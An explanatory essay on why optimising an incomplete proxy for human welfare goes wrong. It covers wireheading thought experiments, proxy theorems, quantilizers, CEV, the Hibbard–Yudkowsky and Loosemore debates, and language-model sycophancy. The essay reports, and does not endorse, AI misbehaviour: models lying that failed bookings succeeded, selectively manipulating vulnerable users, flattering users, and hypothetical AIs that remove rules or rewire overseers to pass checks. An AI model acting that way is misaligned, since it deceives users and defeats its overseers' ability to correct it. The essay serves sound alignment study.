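A more scientific definition of pleasure doesn't solve the problem. Muehlhauser and Helm cite research suggesting that pleasure is a "gloss" that small brain regions called hedonic hotspots add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine that aimed to maximise pleasure in this sense could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to add the strongest possible gloss to everything people feel. It could also rebuild their brains so that a single, easily arranged experience, such as lying still on the ground, gave them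 the greatest possible pleasure. The definition would help the machine do this, because it specifies which brain activity to produce.

Other theories of welfare lead to other problems. A machine with the goal of satisfying people's desires could not satisfy them all, because a person's desires often contradict each other and conflict with other people's. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that the machine could score higher by changing the desires, for example by rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground. A machine with the goal of minimising suffering could achieve it by painlessly killing everyone.

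Preference theorists may count only the desires people had before the rewiring. The designers would then have to write this restriction into the goal, along with rules for ordinary changes of mind, children's desires and the desires of people not yet born. Muehlhauser and Helm call their cases intuition pumps, meaning thought experiments designed to draw out a judgement. They concede that they can't show every moral theory would go wrong in this way.

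### A worked example

Suppose that an AI has 100 units of resource. It spends x units on brain stimulation, which gives 50 units of pleasure per unit of resource, and the rest on ordinary life, which gives 1. (All these figures are invented.) Total pleasure is then

P = 50x + (100 − x) = 100 + 49x

Ordinary life also gives people agency, meaning control over what they do. Stimulation gives them none, so agency is

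A = 100 − x

The designers care about both, and the true value of an outcome to them is √(P × A). But they wrote a goal that includes only pleasure, so P is the proxy.

| Units spent on stimulation (x) | Pleasure (the proxy) | Agency | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 1,325 | 75 | 315 |
| 49 | 2,501 | 51 | 357 |
| 75 | 3,775 | 25 | 307 |
| 90 | 4,510 | 10 | 212 |
| 98 | 4,902 | 2 | 99 |
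| 100 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The AI puts all 100 units into stimulation, because each unit it moves there adds 49 to its score. A split close to half and half would have produced the most true value. The designers would have little warning, because true value more than triples at first and doesn't fall below its starting level until about 98 units have gone into stimulation.

The AI goes all the way to x = 100 because stimulation always gives more pleasure per unit than ordinary life. It would do the same if the figure were 1.01 instead of 50. If further stimulation eventually gave less pleasure than ordinary life, the AI would stop earlier. An AI that could make new brains might avoid this limit by stimulating them once the existing brains were at their maximum.

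The initial improvement depends on how much more pleasure stimulation gives. If a unit of stimulation gave less than twice the pleasure of a unit of ordinary life, true value would fall from the first unit onwards, and the designers might notice the problem in time.

The collapse to 0 at the end depends on multiplying pleasure and agency. If they were added instead, true value would be P + A = 200 + 48x, which is highest at x = 100, where the AI ends up. The AI would then have found the best outcome even though its goal left out agency. If a unit of agency were worth 60 units of pleasure, the sum would fall steadily from 6,100 to 5,000 as x rose from 0 to 100. Addition can make stimulation good or bad, but it can't make a moderate amount excellent and the maximum worthless.

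Multiplying the two goods assumes that a life without any agency is worth nothing, however pleasant. This holds even if the goods have unequal weights. If true value were P^0.9 × A^0.1, it would peak near x = 90 and still be 0 at x = 100. A hedonist would reject any such formula, and so would someone who thinks agency improves a life but isn't essential to it.

### When an omission leads to disaster

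*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which leaving something out of a goal is disastrous. It describes the state of the world, s, by L attributes that people care about, such as pleasure and agency. Utility U rises with each attribute, but the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which combinations are possible. C also rises with each attribute, and each attribute has a minimum value. The AI maximizes a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

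Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If any were higher, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something that the proxy counts. This is why agency falls to 0 in the worked example. They point out that this is not necessarily bad.

The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which pursuing an incomplete proxy to the limit is bad. If, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded), ignoring the attributes' minimum values, then pursuing any incomplete proxy to the limit will bring true utility down to any given level or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds. Loosely, the compactness condition means that a large enough change to the world in any direction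 is either impossible or undesirable.

In the worked example, the possible outcomes satisfy P + 49A ≤ 5,000, so the AI can trade one unit of agency for 49 units of pleasure. If true value is P + A, each trade raises it by 48. Without a minimum for agency, these gains would continue forever, so the set of good outcomes would be unbounded and the condition would fail. If true value is the square root of P × A, the trades become worse as agency runs out, and the outcomes with true value above any given positive number lie in a bounded region.

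Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give more concrete assumptions that are enough to satisfy the condition. Utility and the constraint must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. Increasing any attribute by one unit must always use up at least some fixed amount of what the constraint allows. The utility gained per unit of the constraint used must never rise as an attribute grows, and must tend towards zero. This can happen because further increases in the attribute add less and less utility, or because they use up more and more of what the constraint allows.

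Optimizing an incomplete proxy can reduce utility even when utility is a simple sum, if each extra unit of an attribute takes more resources than the last. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a website recommends content, and its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best choice is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and the other two attributes can't fall below zero, the AI will choose about 7.1 of each attribute it counts and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. The loss is moderate because the omitted attributes can fall only to zero, so the theorem's conclusion that harm can be unlimited depends heavily on how far those attributes can fall.

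The theorem also describes what happens when optimisation reaches its limit, not how soon the harm begins. It assumes that the AI already uses everything the constraint allows, or eventually will, so that more of one good means less of another. Many goods, such as health and freedom, can increase together for a long time before they compete.

One remedy in the paper is for the AI to keep every omitted attribute constant. In the worked example, this would prevent the AI from doing anything, because even one unit of stimulation reduces agency. It would also be hard to build, since the AI would have to avoid changing a long list of things that nobody had written down. Another remedy is for people to revise the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this produces gains, at least for small changes, if the AI doesn't waste resources.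 It also depends on people noticing when the goal needs to change and on the AI letting them change it.

### Adding conditions

Arbital describes what might happen if designers tried to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI by forbidding each bad outcome they saw coming. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After the designers explain what is wrong with this and supply labelled examples, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After more explanation, it proposes a person in a holodeck, a perfectly simulated world. The designers say that people's relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship worth being happy about.

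Each answer is an improvement, but the designers' earlier corrections did not contain the next correction they would need. Someone who has learned that a wired brain is unacceptable has no way to infer that a simulated friend is also unacceptable, because the objection to the friend is not about wires. Arbital calls this a very bad example that may still provide a useful intuition.

A ban on one plan doesn't change how an AI ranks the others, so the AI moves to the next loophole. The plan now at the top is likely to resemble the banned one. Stimulating the brain with wires scores highly because it produces pleasure without the resources needed to provide the life that usually goes with it, and any other plan that does the same will score highly too.

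Suppose the designers in the worked example ban electrodes, but a drug gives 40 units of pleasure per unit of resource and no agency. The AI will spend all 100 units of resource on the drug. Its score drops from 5,000 to 4,000, and true value is still 0. Ordinary life gives 1 unit of pleasure per unit of resource, so it becomes the best plan only after the designers have banned every method that gives more, including those they haven't thought of.

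The designers would do better to set a minimum for agency, the thing they care about. If the goal required agency to be at least 50, the AI would stop at x = 50, and true value would be 357, almost the maximum. But designers who could specify agency well enough to do this could have put it in the goal from the start.

Muehlhauser and Helm distinguish rules outside an AI's goal from rules within it. They expect a powerful machine to treat an outside rule as an obstacle, which it might remove by deleting the rule from its code or by building another machine that lacks it. The machine has no such reason to remove a rule within its goal, but a rule such as "do not harm humans" requires definitions of "harm" and "humans". If the designers define harm as pain in the brain, the machine can follow the rule by altering brains to prevent pain.

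A reader of *Superintelligence 12* proposes a much broader condition. The AI should make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. The reader argues that this condition has no perverse interpretation, and that if an AI can't understand it, there is no reason to think the AI can understand "make ten paperclips".

This is a good argument for small tasks, though it is probably easier to specify a paperclip than the usual course of the world. It is less helpful when the goal is happiness. An AI can't make people much happier while leaving everything as it was, so its designers would have to say which changes were acceptable, which they didn't know how to do in the first place.

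### Optimising less

Telling the AI to stop at "good enough", which economists call satisficing, does not rule out the failure in the worked example, which occurs only when the AI pushes the proxy too far. Suppose the designers ask for at least 2,500 units of pleasure, which the AI reaches at about x = 49, the best point for true value. Even with this ideal target, every plan from x = 49 to x = 100 satisfies it. An AI trying to make sure it reached the target would also have a reason to aim well above it.

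Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI with the goal of making a million paperclips. It could never be absolutely certain that it had made them, so it would go on making more, or build a huge computer to check. The designers could tell it to stop when it was 95% certain, but Bostrom replies that it might still reach that level of certainty in some way they hadn't foreseen.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise way to limit optimisation, which she calls a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the top part of the distribution, which for a 0.1-quantilizer is the top tenth.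 A satisficer might build a powerful maximiser because that would be an effective way to reach its target, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if people rarely would.

The table below gives the average true value that quantilizers achieve in the worked example for two base distributions. x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 in the first, and anywhere from 0 to 10 in the second. The narrower range might arise if the AI copied the behaviour of people who were wary of stimulation.

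| How the AI picks x | Base distribution from 0 to 100 | Base distribution from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole distribution | 285 | 176 |
| At random from the top half | 279 | 207 |
| At random from the top tenth | 145 | 226 |
| At random from the top hundredth | 47 | 230 |
| The plan with the most pleasure | 0 | 230 |

With the wide distribution, the 0.1-quantilizer scores 145. This is much better than the maximiser's 0 but only about half of what the AI would score by ignoring its goal and picking x at random. With the cautious distribution, optimising harder helps, because the range contains no disastrous plans. The quantilizer's safety comes mainly from the people it copies.

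Taylor proved that the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of the base distribution, because the quantilizer never makes any action more than ten times as likely. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the factor is 100. If people would choose some catastrophic plan once in a million times, the 0.1-quantilizer will choose it at most once in 100,000. The guarantee is useful when disasters are this rare, but useless for the wide distribution above, where cost, measured as the amount by which pleasure overstates true value, averages 2,265. The guaranteed limit is then 22,650, which is more than the 5,000 that even the worst plan costs.

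MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Repetition is a problem because the factor of ten can apply at each step, so an AI that quantilizes ten successive choices separately could make some sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as before.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilization in three simple simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a car between two hills was supposed to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot was supposed to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer was assumed not to want.

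An ordinary reinforcement learning agent exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers trained on the best of several hundred or several thousand human attempts did better than this agent on the true objective in every task. Compared with an agent that imitated all the attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer did clearly better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task that a theoretical guarantee covered. The claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

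Developers of language models do something loosely similar when they penalise a model in training for drifting too far from its original behaviour. But it isn't clear how to build a true quantilizer from such a model. One researcher calls how to train one an open problem, in a reply to a reader of the newsletter published by Forethought, a research organisation.

### Letting the machine work out what people want

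The designers might instead let the machine learn the goal from examples of good and bad outcomes, but Muehlhauser and Helm warn that it may learn the wrong lesson. They repeat a story, possibly apocryphal, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs of a forest. The network did well at first, even on photographs it had not been trained on, but it failed on a new set taken in the same forest. It had learned to detect shadows instead of tanks, because the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without were taken on a cloudy one.

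Teaching an AI with examples of happy lives would have a similar flaw. The people in the examples have friends, projects and freedom as well as pleasant feelings, and almost none of them has an electrode in the brain. The AI could conclude that only pleasant feelings matter or that all of these things do, and either conclusion would fit the examples.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that the AI should work out what people would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. In a sense Fred wants box B, because it holds the diamond, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of wanting "volition".

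The proposal extends this idea to humanity. The AI's goal would be what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these idealised wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement is not decided by majority vote.

Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong when the AI predicts such wishes. "Spread" occurs when the AI can't tell which of several things a person would want. "Muddle" occurs when the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not given one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. As these increase, the AI should become much more reluctant to do something new and slightly more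 reluctant to prevent something. If the predictions are too chaotic, it should ask a programmer or shut itself down safely.

This should make it hard for an AI to wire up everyone's brain, because the AI would need clear and widespread agreement among the idealised wishes, while a smaller number of strong objections could stop it. The goal also avoids making anyone's current theory of welfare permanent.

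But someone still has to specify the procedure for predicting these wishes. Yudkowsky points out that calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" doesn't make it so. His example is a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. A procedure could also fail less obviously, for example by misjudging which changes would make someone "more the person they wished they were".

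Muehlhauser and Helm favour this general approach but list several unsolved problems with it. Nobody knows which procedure to use, whose wishes to include, how far people's wishes would converge, or whether any computer could carry out the calculation. The evidence about people's actual wishes is also unreliable. In an experiment they describe, researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs and handed the man the one he had rejected. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they had chosen that face.

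Brain stimulation raises a further problem, because trying it might change what a person wants. An AI that asks what Fred would want if he knew more has to decide whether this includes knowing what the electrode feels like. If it does, the AI may have to model a Fred who has felt the current and, like Olds's rats, will do almost anything to get it again. If it doesn't, Fred is judging something he has never experienced. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest using the desires people would have if those desires were shaped only by processes they approve of. Fred could then rule out the electrode as a way of forming his desires, but his present opinion of electrodes, which may be uninformed, would then determine what his idealised self wants.

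## Would an intelligent machine know what its makers meant?

Muehlhauser and Helm, like Yudkowsky, assume that designers have to build concern for people's real wishes into a machine. A common objection is that this is unnecessary, because a machine clever enough to rewire every human brain would realise that nobody had asked it to. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised this objection in 2006 to defend his own proposal. In 2014 Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, developed it into an argument that the scenario contradicts itself.

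### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued against controlling robots with laws such as Isaac Asimov's, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being, because laws are always ambiguous. He disliked the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as the source of their reward, which would be positive when people were happy and negative when they were not.

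Hibbard saw one way this could go wrong. If the machine's values came down to a single number, such as average happiness, it might earn a reward when unhappy people died. (Three people who score 8, 8 and 2 average 6, which rises to 8 if the third one dies.) He recommended a mother's love as a model, since a mother values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He did not discuss what the machine would do if it found something other than a happy person that the recogniser would accept.

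In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later MIRI), circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a neural network trained on smiling human faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If so, a superintelligence with that network hard-wired into its motives might tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

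Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called these assumptions contradictory because they require an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. He pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn that difference, and he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

There is no contradiction if the two abilities belong to different parts of the machine. In Hibbard's 2001 design, engineers build the recogniser first and fix it in place. The intelligence that might control a galaxy comes later and gets its reward from the recogniser. Similarly, a student can know that an essay is nonsense and still hand it in because the marking software gives high scores for long words.

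Yudkowsky (2006) made a similar point in the email *Re: Two draft papers*. The AI is the code, so there is no separate AI to review the code and reject it if it does the wrong thing. A network the size of a galaxy would have the same fault if it learned from the same examples in the same way. Testing would miss the fault, as with the weaker nursery robot, because a young AI can't make molecular smiley faces and nobody gets a chance to tell it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, the reward from a vast number of tiny faces outweighs the frowns of everyone on Earth.

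### Telling things apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile. Any program can do that by comparing the pixels. He asked instead whether the AI would sort the two into the categories Hibbard had in mind, and the pictures alone don't determine the answer. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, he points out that someone classifying artworks might say the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint.

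The essay also counts the possible ways to sort pictures into smiles and non-smiles. A smaller example than the essay's shows the method. If each picture has only four pixels, each black or white, there are 2^4 = 16 possible pictures and 2^16 = 65,536 ways to sort them. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, the other six can be sorted in 2^6 = 64 ways, all consistent with the labels. For the essay's pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, any realistic number of labels leaves almost all the possible pictures unlabeled. Which category the AI learns then depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some ways of sorting to others.

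Labelled examples therefore can't guarantee that a learner will find the intended category, but it may still do so, since some biases work very well in practice. People learn what a smile is from far fewer pictures than the count would seem to require.

Hibbard (2006), replying under the same title, relied on this last fact. People constantly depend on agreeing about categories, and he thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". That condition makes the outcome depend on what the machine is rewarded for, which was Yudkowsky's point, and intelligence helps only once the reward is right.

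By then Hibbard no longer wanted the recogniser to be hard-wired. In 2004 he had proposed that the machine keep learning what happiness is, with people's agreement as the reward for getting it right. Happiness, as the machine currently understood it, would be the reward for everything else it did. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. In *Magical Categories* he objected that the new machine would mass-produce things it judged to resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

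Hibbard also listed safeguards. The machine would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so it would gain nothing by killing miserable people. It would give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and it would model what makes each person happy in the long term. These safeguards are sensible responses to the fault he had found in 2001, but they don't clearly rule out electrodes, because a person with a permanently stimulated brain is alive, is not unhappy, and may stay that way for decades.

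Hibbard's appeal to consensus is also much stronger against smiley faces than against wireheading. Nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human being, but people disagree about whether someone under constant stimulation is happy, and a hedonist may well say yes. Hibbard claimed only that the AI would follow the consensus where one exists. *Magical Categories* gives a comparable case. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage, because nobody in ancient Greece had to make that decision.

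An AI that recognized smiles perfectly would still have the wrong goal. Suppose its category of smiles matched Hibbard's exactly and excluded every picture and doll. Yudkowsky expected that a powerful AI would then wire people's real faces into a permanent smile and start making copies. It would be classifying smiles correctly, but smiles were only a proxy for happiness.

### Loosemore's charge of contradiction

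Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, took his title from Marcus's example and aimed to show that no such machine could exist. His argument has four premises:

1. The machine is so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
2. Such a machine knows that its reasoning is fallible, including the reasoning that led from its goal statement to its plan.
3. When its makers protest that the dopamine drip is the result of a design error, their protest is strong evidence of one.
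4. A coherent system does not treat a conclusion as beyond doubt when it knows that the conclusion may be wrong and has strong evidence that it is.

The machine would therefore give up the drip. A machine that went ahead anyway would be so incoherent that it could hardly be as intelligent as the first premise requires.

Loosemore defends the second premise by arguing that an intelligent machine would know that many of its abstract terms have no clear application in the world, that its probabilities contain errors, and that new information can overturn its beliefs. It would also know that it has to cut its searches short for lack of resources, so a conclusion may depend on where it stopped. He says the wireheading scenario makes sense only if we assume the machine ignores all this, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He finds the same assumption in Muehlhauser and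 Helm's genie, which takes its instructions literally.

Loosemore's opponents often accuse critics like him of crediting machines with human values. He replies that he never mentions human values in his argument and that he holds the machine to ordinary standards of consistency, whatever it values.

He has also argued that the fault could not be limited to one subject. If the machine ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip, it has presumably been ignoring evidence all along, and if so, it would never have become superintelligent.

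### Knowing and caring

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online response to Loosemore, answers no. It describes Yudkowsky's view as being that the AI listens to the protest, believes it, and understands that its makers now regard its goal as a mistake. The AI "just won't care", because nobody programmed it to want what its makers want.

The nursery robot shows where the two sides disagree. Feeding and rocking the baby gave 440 minutes of quiet at the microphone, and unplugging the microphone gave 480. Suppose the parents explain that they wanted a contented baby, and the robot believes them. It now understands better what they want, but neither score has changed. If the robot values quiet at the microphone, the explanation gives it no reason to change its choice, and it can unplug the microphone without being inconsistent.

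Now suppose the robot's goal is to do what the parents meant, and it treats their instruction as evidence of that. The invented figures below give the value of each plan under two interpretations of the instruction.

| Plan | Value if the parents meant a quiet microphone | Value if they meant a contented baby |
|---|---|---|
| Feed and rock the baby | 440 | 440 |
| Unplug the microphone | 480 | 200 |

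If the robot starts out 90% sure that they meant a quiet microphone, unplugging it has an expected value of 0.9 × 480 + 0.1 × 200 = 452, which is more than 440, so the robot unplugs it. If the protest lowers its confidence to 10%, the expected value of unplugging falls to 0.1 × 480 + 0.9 × 200 = 228, and the robot goes back to feeding and rocking.

Loosemore's argument works for this robot but not for the other. Both know they can make mistakes, and both treat the protest as evidence of what the parents intended, but only this one's goal depends on that intention. Loosemore's third premise conflates two kinds of error. A plan can be a bad way of reaching the goal, or a good way of reaching a goal that the makers should not have written. The protest shows the second kind, which is the makers' mistake and not a flaw in the machine's reasoning.

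This also answers the claim that a machine that ignored its makers' protests would have ignored everything else. A robot that is wrong about the temperature of the milk will get more crying, so it has a reason to correct its belief. Pursuing a goal that its makers regret does not lead to more crying, so it has no similar reason to change the goal. Similarly, someone who learns that a taste for sugar evolved because it helped their ancestors survive does not stop liking cake.

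In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky connects this point to Hume's law, the principle that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. If the principle is right, a machine could know every fact about human wishes and still have almost any goal. He concludes that intelligence alone does not prevent the smiley-face outcome. The principle does not establish how likely such a machine is, which depends on how people build it.

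Some of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Loosemore complains that his opponents have replaced the ordinary meaning, which takes human beings as the standard, with a technical one that suits a relentless optimiser. He may be right about the word, but a machine that can out-plan everyone who tries to stop it is dangerous whether or not it counts as intelligent.

### Goals without a goal statement

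Loosemore has a better objection, which is that the reply that the AI understands but doesn't care assumes a machine built with its understanding isolated from its goal. He calls such designs Canonical Logical AI. They represent the world in explicit statements with clear meanings, and a separate part holds the goal statements and a utility function. New knowledge can improve such a machine's picture of the world without reaching the part that holds the goal.

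His alternative is a swarm relaxation system, made of many small elements linked by weak constraints. Many of the elements don't stand for anything specific, and they all keep adjusting until they satisfy as many of the constraints as they can. Motivation would work the same way as thought, so the system would have no single goal statement that could be badly worded, and every decision would take a great deal of context into account. He observed that nobody had built a logical AI with general intelligence, whereas some seven billion swarm relaxation systems already existed in the form of humans.

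Suppose such a system considers the dopamine drip. The pleasure counts for +10, people's refusal for −4, the loss of their ordinary lives for −3, and the makers' protest for −5. (These figures are invented, and a real system would not simply add them up.) The total is −2, so the system rejects the drip. A machine with pleasure as its only goal would have accepted it, so this design has an advantage.

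If training had given pleasure twice the weight, however, the total would be +8 and the drip would go ahead. The system would still consider refusal, ordinary life and the protest, but they would no longer outweigh the pleasure. Spreading a goal over many constraints prevents one badly worded sentence from causing a disaster, but someone or something still has to set the strengths of those constraints, and may set them wrongly. Loosemore's seven billion examples also include many confidence tricksters, who understand what their victims want and cheat them anyway.

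He ends with the hopeful prediction that even a badly designed logical machine would notice its contradiction and rebuild itself as a swarm relaxation system, with the code that checks its makers' intentions in a secure place. Without the contradiction, it has no such motive. Like the rock-collecting agent that avoided its user, it would count a change of goal as a loss. (Yudkowsky had considered checking code as well, and warned that an AI might satisfy the check by rewiring the programmers so that they approved.)

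Loosemore's premises that a highly capable machine would know it is fallible and would understand a protest both hold up well. But it doesn't follow that the machine would give up its plan, unless it already cares about what its makers meant. His criticism of the goal module still holds in a different form: an argument about how a machine would obey a literal goal statement has little bearing on machines that don't have one.

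### What language models add

Today's most capable AI systems are language models, which are large neural networks and so closer to Loosemore's second type of design than to his first. They have also learned human categories, as Hibbard expected machines would. When asked whether someone who wants to make people happier is asking for electrodes in people's brains, a leading model will answer no and give sensible reasons.

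The training of language models nevertheless partly resembles Hibbard's 2001 proposal. Developers often train one model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores as the reward for another. The first model serves the same purpose as Hibbard's recogniser, but it predicts approval instead of recognising smiles. A language model may understand what its developers want far better than this reward measures it, but the training still strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

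According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had made several changes that looked beneficial individually, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It judged that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

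Before release, the update scored well in tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and went ahead with the release. The new signal rewarded answers that users liked, and the trial partly measured the same thing, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting the fault.

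GPT-4o probably still knew the difference between flattery and help after the update, which likely changed what the model tended to do and left its knowledge mostly intact, though OpenAI's account doesn't report a test of this. The episode also doesn't show that the model wanted approval. By Turner's argument about reward, training could have strengthened a habit of agreeing without creating any aim beyond it.

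Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on the approval of simulated users, played by other language models. The settings were therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on whether to do something risky, and political questions. The models reliably developed harmful ways of winning approval. They learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, and one encouraged a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through his working week.

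The most telling result came from a mixed population in which only 2% of the simulated users would reward this kind of manipulation. The model learned to recognise and manipulate those users and behaved properly with the others, so it had not lost the ability to give a decent answer. Its understanding of people made its pursuit of approval more precise and harder to notice in an ordinary check of its conversations.

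Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler. The models were small and are now old, and the researchers designed some of the simulated users to approve of harmful behaviour. The experiment shows what training on approval can produce when such users exist, but it did not measure how common they are.

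### Approval and wellbeing

Studies suggest that people can approve of things that are not good for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again, so a developer who trained a model on their ratings would be rewarding flattery.

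The evidence on loneliness is more mixed. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. In a further study, the benefit recurred over a week. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more. A system that makes people feel better in the short run may or may not be doing them real good, and we can't tell which from a rating taken at the end of a conversation.

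This is still far from human wireheading. A flattering model works through words, which people can doubt, dispute or stop reading, and the pleasure it gives is mild. None of these experiments involved a system that acted directly on anyone's brain, or one shown to have people's pleasure as its goal. Flattery resembles wireheading in that it gives people a reward, praise, without the achievement that normally leads to it.

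A model that wins approval by giving a worse but more pleasing answer is exploiting a poor measure. If it makes a user more dependent or less critical, so that she approves of answers she would once have rejected, it comes closer to agent wireheading, because it has started to alter the judgment used to measure its answers.

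## Hedonium, orgasmium and utilitronium

A person whose brain is permanently stimulated still needs food, warmth and someone or something to keep the current on. An AI designed to maximize pleasure, regardless of whose it is, could save those resources by producing pleasure without people. It would make hedonium, also called orgasmium, which is the matter that yields the most pleasure from given resources.

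Utilitronium is a broader term than hedonium. It means matter arranged to maximise whatever a given utility function values, so hedonium is utilitronium only for an agent whose utility function counts pleasure. The usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. For this AI, utilitronium is paperclips, which feel nothing, and hedonium would be raw material for more of them.

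People often conflate the terms. On an old discussion page of the wiki for LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, one contributor objected to treating orgasmium and utilitronium as the same topic. Utilitronium need not be sentient, the contributor wrote, while orgasmium "will experience maximum utility". Another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word should be bliss or happiness instead of utility, because nobody necessarily experiences utility. *Hedonium*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a site about doing good effectively, says that some writers use "utilitronium" as a synonym for hedonium, while others use it for whatever a utilitarian thinks is ultimately valuable, which might be satisfied preferences.

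The ending "-onium" suggests a uniform substance, like a metal. Such a substance could suit a simple goal, but according to LessWrong's utilitronium entry, no homogeneous arrangement of matter would be best for someone with more complex values. A person who values friendship, music and discovery, for example, would want a future with many different things in it.

### Where the words came from

The model for these words was "computronium", matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. On 7 June 2010, a user called PeerInfinity created the utilitronium page on LessWrong, noting that the idea had come up in forum comments but was not on Wikipedia and was hard to find with a search engine. Within days the page included a version for classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. This version, which is equivalent to hedonium, would probably be computronium that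 simulated minds feeling the highest pleasure a mind can feel.

The first version of the page linked to "utilitronium shockwave". A revision of 14 July defined this as converting all matter in the universe into utilitronium as quickly as possible, spreading outwards at the speed of light. Another edit that day changed the speed to "nearly at the speed of light".

The origins of the terms "utilitronium shockwave" and "orgasmium" are unsettled. "Utilitronium shockwave" dates back to at least June 2010, and "orgasmium" to at least January 2011, when Nesov replied on the discussion page. PeerInfinity's note suggests that the underlying idea is older than both dates.

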